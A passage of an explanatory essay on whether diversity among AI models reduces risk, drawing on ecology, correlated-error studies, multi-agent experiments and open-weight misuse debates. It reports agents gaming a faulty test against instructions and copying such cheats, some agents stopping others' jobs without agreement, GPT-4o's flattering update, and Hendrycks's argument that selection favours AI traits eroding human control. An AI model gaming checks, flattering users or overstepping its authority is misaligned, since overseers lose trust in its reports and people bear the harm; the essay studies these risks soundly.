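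The most direct test of disparity is whether models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models pick the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions that both answer wrongly.

| Data | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face leaderboard | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
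| Stanford's HELM leaderboard | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Shared companies and architectures only partly explained why models made similar errors. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a typical pair from different companies and with different architectures still gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. Sharing a company added about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture added about 8. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

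The comparison with chance makes the overlap look larger than it is. It assumes that every wrong option is equally tempting, but exam writers include wrong answers that look plausible, and human candidates choose the same ones. Some of the answer keys are also wrong. Both leaderboards drew on a test called MMLU, and Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues estimated in *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) that 6.49% of its questions contain errors. If the key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will appear to have made the same mistake. This could account for some of the extra agreement among the most accurate models.

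Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and compared the ratings with their own. The models' differences from the human ratings were also strongly correlated, at about 0.65 for models from different companies. Again, an odd human rating would make all the models look wrong in the same direction. There is good evidence that models share errors, but the extent is probably smaller than the headline figures.

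Different models often give similar responses even to requests with no single right answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 responses from each of 25 open and closed models to each of 100 real requests of this kind. They measured similarity with embeddings, on a scale where unrelated responses scored between 0.1 and 0.2. The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 0.81, and when asked to advertise a phone case, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our".

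In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that responses to unrelated requests set too low a baseline, since any two responses to the same request, such as descriptions of a phone case, will have a lot in common. They instead compared pairs of responses that expressed different ideas in answer to the same request, and found a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. The bottom of Jiang and colleagues' range is therefore about what one would expect from models with different ideas. Some of the effect remained, since responses in the original study exceeded a similarity of 0.8 two to three times as often as the different-idea pairs did.

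The two groups also disagreed about the best-known example, a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues had described two clusters of responses, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues examined responses that Jiang's team had collected from 43 open-weight models and found that 90.2% compared time to a river and 3.3% to weaving. That is one cluster with many small exceptions, which suggests even less variety for this request than Jiang and colleagues had described. But time was among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried.

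People use river metaphors too, and Jiang and colleagues didn't collect human responses for comparison. Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett compared models' responses with people's on other creative tasks in 2025. According to Kim and colleagues, Wenger and Kenett found that the models' responses were much more alike than people's were.

### Breeds, species and body plans

Open models have become more varied in one important respect, because more organisations now train their own. In June, Brand and Lambert (2026) wrote in *Latest open artifacts (#22)* that a handful of mostly Chinese companies had dominated open releases a year earlier, and that smaller companies from all over the world had since joined them. JetBrains, which sells programming tools, and Photoroom, which sells photo-editing software, train small models for their own products. Nvidia has released an experimental language model that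 can write one token at a time, as nearly all others do, or use diffusion, which refines many parts of the output at once and is common in image generators.

Governments also want their own models. In 2025 South Korea selected five companies and laboratories to build national models, and by February 2026 three Korean models were among the most popular on Hugging Face at the same time. In Switzerland, public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in 2025. They trained it from scratch on text in more than 1,000 languages, with about 40% of the text not in English. These projects go against the drift towards English that Laufer and colleagues found among derivatives.

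A model trained from scratch isn't derived from another model, but it is less independent in other ways. Brand and Lambert observed that developers borrow training methods, architectures and data from one another's open releases. They counted this among the strengths of the open ecosystem, and it does help small teams build good models, but it also makes the models more alike.

The surge that followed LLaMA looks much more like dog breeding than the Cambrian explosion. Breeders start with an existing animal and select for the traits they want. Within a modest number of generations, they can get a greyhound or a dachshund, which look very different and are good at different things but are still dogs. Developers made Alpaca, Vicuna and the thousands of later derivatives in much the same way. The comparison also fits the finding that models derived from the same base change in the same direction,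 since their developers want similar things.

Qwen, Mistral and the national models are more like separate species, because their developers trained them from scratch. Most still have the same body plan, a transformer trained to predict the next token in a huge collection of text, much of it from the web. How much weight to give the exceptions is partly a matter of judgement, because AI researchers have no agreed equivalent of the list of anatomical features that palaeontologists can use to score fossil arthropods.

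Diffusion image generators are a stronger candidate for a new body plan, because they differ from LLaMA in method, training data and output. Longpre and colleagues found that diffusion models grew from less than 1% to 20% of Hugging Face's downloads within about a year. But that rise began with Stable Diffusion, six months before Meta released LLaMA.

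## Does a diverse population of models reduce risk?

Ecologists have disagreed since the 1950s about whether diversity makes an ecosystem more stable. In 1958 Charles Elton argued that it does, partly because pests overrun fields of a single crop more easily than natural forests. In 1972 Robert May gave a mathematical reason to expect the opposite.

### What steadies an ecosystem

May imagined a community of S species whose populations are in balance. Each species, left to itself, would recover from a small disturbance at a rate that he set to 1. He then linked the species at random. The connectance, C, is the probability that one species affects another, and σ is the typical strength of the effect, which is equally likely to be helpful or harmful. May showed that a large community of this kind will almost certainly recover from a small disturbance if

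σ√(SC) < 1

and almost certainly won't if the left side is greater than 1. With a strength of 0.4 and a connectance of 0.5, ten species give 0.89, which is stable, and twenty give 1.26, which is not. The formula is only approximate for communities this small, but it was within 30% of computer simulations even for four species.

In this model, instability comes from the number and strength of the links. The formula doesn't measure how different the species are, so it describes a risk of connecting many things, whether or not they are alike. The arrangement of the links also matters. In one set of simulations, communities of 12 species were almost never stable when links could connect any two species, but 35% were stable when the same number of links were confined to three separate groups of four.

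Many natural communities look too large and too connected to satisfy May's condition, according to the Allesina Lab website. One explanation is that the links between real species aren't random. In *Stability criteria for complex ecosystems*, Stefano Allesina and Si Tang showed that links between predators and prey stabilise a community, while competition and mutual help destabilise it. Verdon hoped that many rival AI developers would produce a "stable, adversarial equilibrium of powers", as he put it on the Lex Fridman Podcast. Companies aren't species, but ecology gives little reason to expect competition alone to produce such an equilibrium.

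Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau argued for diversity in 1999 by describing what they called the insurance effect. Species respond differently to the weather, so a dry summer may stunt one grass and spare another, and their combined growth changes less than the growth of either. This is compatible with May's result because he asked whether every population returns to its old level, while Yachi and Loreau asked whether the total stays steady.

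The best-known field evidence comes from Minnesota. *Biodiversity and ecosystem stability in a decade-long grassland experiment* (Tilman, Reich and Knops, 2006) reports on 168 plots sown with 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 species of prairie plant, chosen at random from a list of 18. Each August for ten years, researchers clipped strips of every plot and weighed the plants. They defined a plot's stability as its average total yield divided by the standard deviation of that yield from year to year. The 16-species plots were about 70% more stable than the single-species plots, over a decade in which growing-season rainfall varied more than twofold. Individual species, however, were less stable in the diverse plots.

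Part of this is averaging. Tilman and colleagues found that the variance of a species' yield rose with its average yield to the power of 1.6. Suppose sixteen species replace one, each yields a sixteenth as much, and they fluctuate independently. Each then has about 1.2% of the original variance, and all sixteen together have 19% of it, which would make the total 2.3 times as stable. The actual gain was smaller, presumably because the species shared some bad years and a few of them dominated each plot. The diverse plots also had 180% more plant matter than the single-species plots over the last five years, so a swing of a given size was a smaller share of the total.

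A farmer who needs a reliable supply of fodder benefits from all this. The farmer's counterpart in AI is an economy that depends on thousands of systems at once. But a patient whose clinic runs a faulty model isn't helped by the better model at another clinic.

### When a second model helps

The earlier examples of redundancy assumed that models fail independently or are exact copies. Real models are somewhere in between. If two models each fail with probability p, and the correlation between their failures is ρ, then

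P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

P(at least one fails) = 2p − P(both fail)

For two models that each fail 10% of the time, this gives:

| Correlation | Both fail | At least one fails |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 1% | 19% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 14.5% |
| 1 (copies) | 10% | 10% |

The two columns add up to 20% in every row, so diversity raises one by as much as it lowers the other. It therefore helps when only one system needs to work, but hurts when a single bad system can cause harm.

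Suppose two models check the same X-ray, and a doctor looks again if either flags a tumour. The check misses a tumour only if both models do, so the hospital wants models that make different mistakes. The check also raises more false alarms, since either model can raise one. Someone who wants help writing ransomware also needs only one model that works, and can try one after another until the safeguards of one fail. A varied supply of models makes that search easier.

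Lower failure rates help in both cases. Two copies of a model that fails 5% of the time would do better than the half-correlated pair in both columns. A hospital that chose a less accurate second model for variety could therefore do worse than if it had used only the best model. How often this would happen depends on ρ, which can't be taken from the shared errors that Kim and colleagues measured, because they looked only at questions that both models got wrong.

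Diversity helps most clearly when simultaneous failures do much more harm than scattered ones. If a thousand companies use the same model and it fails one day in ten, all thousand are affected on that day. If each company uses a different model, and the models fail independently at the same rate, about a hundred companies are affected on any given day. The average is the same, but repair crews, insurers and courts can cope much more easily with a hundred failures at once than with a thousand. This is the same effect as in the grassland result, and it is the best reason to worry about a monoculture.

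### What competition selects for

These calculations treat the models as fixed, but competition changes them, and a varied population gives it more variants to select from. In 1930 the statistician and biologist R. A. Fisher showed that natural selection raises a population's average fitness at a rate equal to the genetic variance in fitness. Verdon likes variance for roughly this reason, since it lets a system adapt, but Dan Hendrycks fears what the system will adapt to.

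Hendrycks set out his argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) and summarised it with Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023). Natural selection needs variation, a way of passing traits on, and differences in how widely the variants spread. AI meets these conditions because developers make many versions, build new ones from the successful ones and drop those that nobody uses. Hendrycks thinks selection often favours selfish traits, meaning traits that expand AI systems' influence at people's expense, whether or not the systems intend it. If an AI system helps engineers build a more intelligent successor that happens to be harder to understand, he counts that as selfish because people lose some control. A company that refuses to use such a system may fall behind one that accepts it.

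When Fridman put this argument to him, Verdon agreed that AI is evolving but said that people do the selecting, by keeping the models with "high utility to us" running. He compared this to how people "domesticated wolves and turned them into dogs", and expected it to produce highly aligned AI, meaning AI that does what people want. He also doubted that AI on its own would outcompete people working with AI. Fridman replied that nobody can foresee all the consequences of such a fast process, and that the damage could be very large. Verdon answered that the benefits could be very large too, which is true but doesn't answer the objection.

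The comparison with dogs is good but limited. Breeders could watch how a dog behaved before deciding whether to breed it, and the harm from a mistake was limited to a bite or a few lost sheep. Breeders also got the temperament that owners wanted, but a dog that is well aligned with its owner, such as a fighting dog, can be dangerous to others.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o illustrated both sides of the argument on a small scale. The updated model flattered users excessively, and OpenAI later said that training on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed. So selection by users had favoured a trait that was bad for them. But people complained, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. Verdon expects a market to correct faults this way, but the correction worked here because the fault was obvious and OpenAI still controlled the only copies.

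Hendrycks's argument also has a gap, because people ordinarily decide which models to copy, and developers can retrain a model between versions. For selfish traits to win, competition must push people to give up that control, or hide the traits from them, faster than they can respond. Hendrycks gives reasons to expect such pressure but can't show how strong it will be. In either account, variety speeds up selection for whatever traits competition already favors.

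### Experiments with groups of agents

Several experiments in 2026 tested what happens when many AI agents, models that can use tools and act over many steps, work alongside one another. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single agent acting for several people with a team in which each person had their own agent. It covered 77 scenarios in four simulated settings, with up to five models.

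In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight computing budget that was too small for all their jobs. A single agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result. Teams of Opus 5 agents achieved 30% when they could message each other and 7% when they couldn't. Many agents in the larger teams did nothing. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In another setting, agents placed group orders or bookings, and one person had made a special request. Someone almost always sent the request to the agent that completed the order, but in a third to half of cases the message arrived after that agent had finished.

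Better rules often fixed the problem. In a simulated clinic where urgent patients needed same-day appointments, Opus 5 teams succeeded 70.5% of the time, compared with 84.3% for the single agent. Telling every agent to insist on a same-day visit, act on information from other callers and book before ending the call raised the teams' success rate to 95.3%.

These results count against the idea that spreading control among independent agents is automatically safer. They are much weaker evidence about diversity, because Paliskara and colleagues reported results for one model at a time, varying the number of agents but not mixing models. The models did behave differently. In the computing setting, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other people's jobs without agreement between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. In a mixed team, agents that don't interfere with others'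 jobs might lose computing resources to those that do.

Similarity can also make a group of agents less productive. In an experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents with identical instructions each had to choose between two services without seeing the others' choices. One service could complete six jobs and the other could complete two. When all nine saw that the larger service was working and chose it, they completed six jobs and left the smaller one idle. If each had chosen at random, with an 81% chance of picking the larger service, they would have completed 7.29 on average. The agents lost jobs because they all made the same choice, but randomizing their choices may be enough to remedy this without training a different model.

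The most worrying of these experiments concern imitation. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna. The agents received programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code would always fail. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or stop and report the problem.

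When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' code. Of those who saw a cheat that the system had accepted, 94% went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw them still cheated.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent could see the work of six neighbours. He planted one persistent cheat and 64 honest agents in each network. When the honest agents stayed silent, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. But none of the 3,055 agents cheated on a second problem, so the spread of cheating depends heavily on the task.

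All the agents in these networks ran the same model. A mixture might have resisted better, since Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases when Vaid showed it an accepted cheat. Farmers already mix crop varieties to limit disease. In 2000 Youyong Zhu and colleagues reported that when farmers in Yunnan, China, planted susceptible rice among resistant varieties, the fungal disease blast was 94% less severe than in fields of the susceptible rice alone.

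But Vaid didn't test mixed networks, and two of his results suggest that adding resistant agents might not be enough. Cheating spread even though a quarter of the agents in each network were honest by design. In a separate experiment, seeing honest teammates fail the faulty test raised other agents' cheating rate from 0% to 14%. Having the honest agents post warnings did help, and held cheating in the networks at 12%. It is also hard to predict which models will resist. Vaid cites another 2026 study, in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats from its teammates far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

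### Attackers and weights that nobody can recall

Few critics of open models are arguing about diversity. Hendrycks addresses the ecological picture, since he accepts that AI is evolving and expects it to go badly, but he is writing about competing AI systems in general, open or closed. The British agencies discussed below are concerned with what happens when anyone can download a capable model, which would concern them even if there were only one such model.

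In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC's *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, by David Chismon and two colleagues, described attackers using software that security testers had designed to find weaknesses. They wrote that attacks had become cheaper because criminals could combine this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers", who sell unauthorised access to companies' closed models.

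This is good evidence that attackers use open models, but it doesn't show that a greater variety of them increases the risk, since an attacker needs only one that is good enough. The agency also didn't estimate how many of the attacks would have happened without open models. Chismon and his colleagues added that none of the weaknesses were new, that the tools were easy to detect for now, and that ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything they had seen.

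The other main objection is that nobody can undo the release of an open-weight model, whereas OpenAI could withdraw its flattering update. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, warns that people can strip the safeguards from an open-weight model and run copies where no one can monitor them. It calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible" for models with dangerous capabilities. Because released models stay available, each new one gives attackers another to try.

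Defenders of open release reply that researchers should measure marginal risk, the harm that open models add to what people could already do with closed models and other tools. In 2024, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed starting with a specific threat, assessing how serious it is without open models and how well existing defences work, and then looking for evidence that open models make it worse. They found that most research on misuse hadn't followed these steps. By this standard, the NCSC's account supports a limited criticism of open models. They have helped to make familiar attacks faster and cheaper, but attackers can also buy access to closed models.

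The test is fair for a single release but can mislead when there are many. Once one open model can automate a break-in, an equally capable one adds almost no risk, and a slightly better one adds only a little. A reviewer could therefore approve every model in a long series without asking whether the total increase in risk was acceptable.

Advocates also point out that defenders can use the same models, as Hugging Face did when it analysed the attack on its own systems. In an earlier assessment, the NCSC said that capable open models probably make it easier to build tools for both attack and defence. But Martin reported that Chismon expects AI to help attackers more in the short term, because automated defences aren't yet mature enough to rely on.

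The remaining reply, which Verdon made to Fridman, is that one of the biggest existential risks is a very small group controlling AI, especially if the government joins forces with the companies that control the flow of information. Concentrated power could be as hard to reverse as a release of weights, so irreversibility is a reason to be cautious about both. In practice, the two sides disagree about how far open models should trail the best closed ones. Verdon wants them close behind, while the researchers at AISI value the gap because it gives defenders with access to the strongest closed models time to prepare before similar abilities become available without safeguards. The disagreement became more pressing in April 2026, when two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest advances in hacking ability that the institute had recorded.
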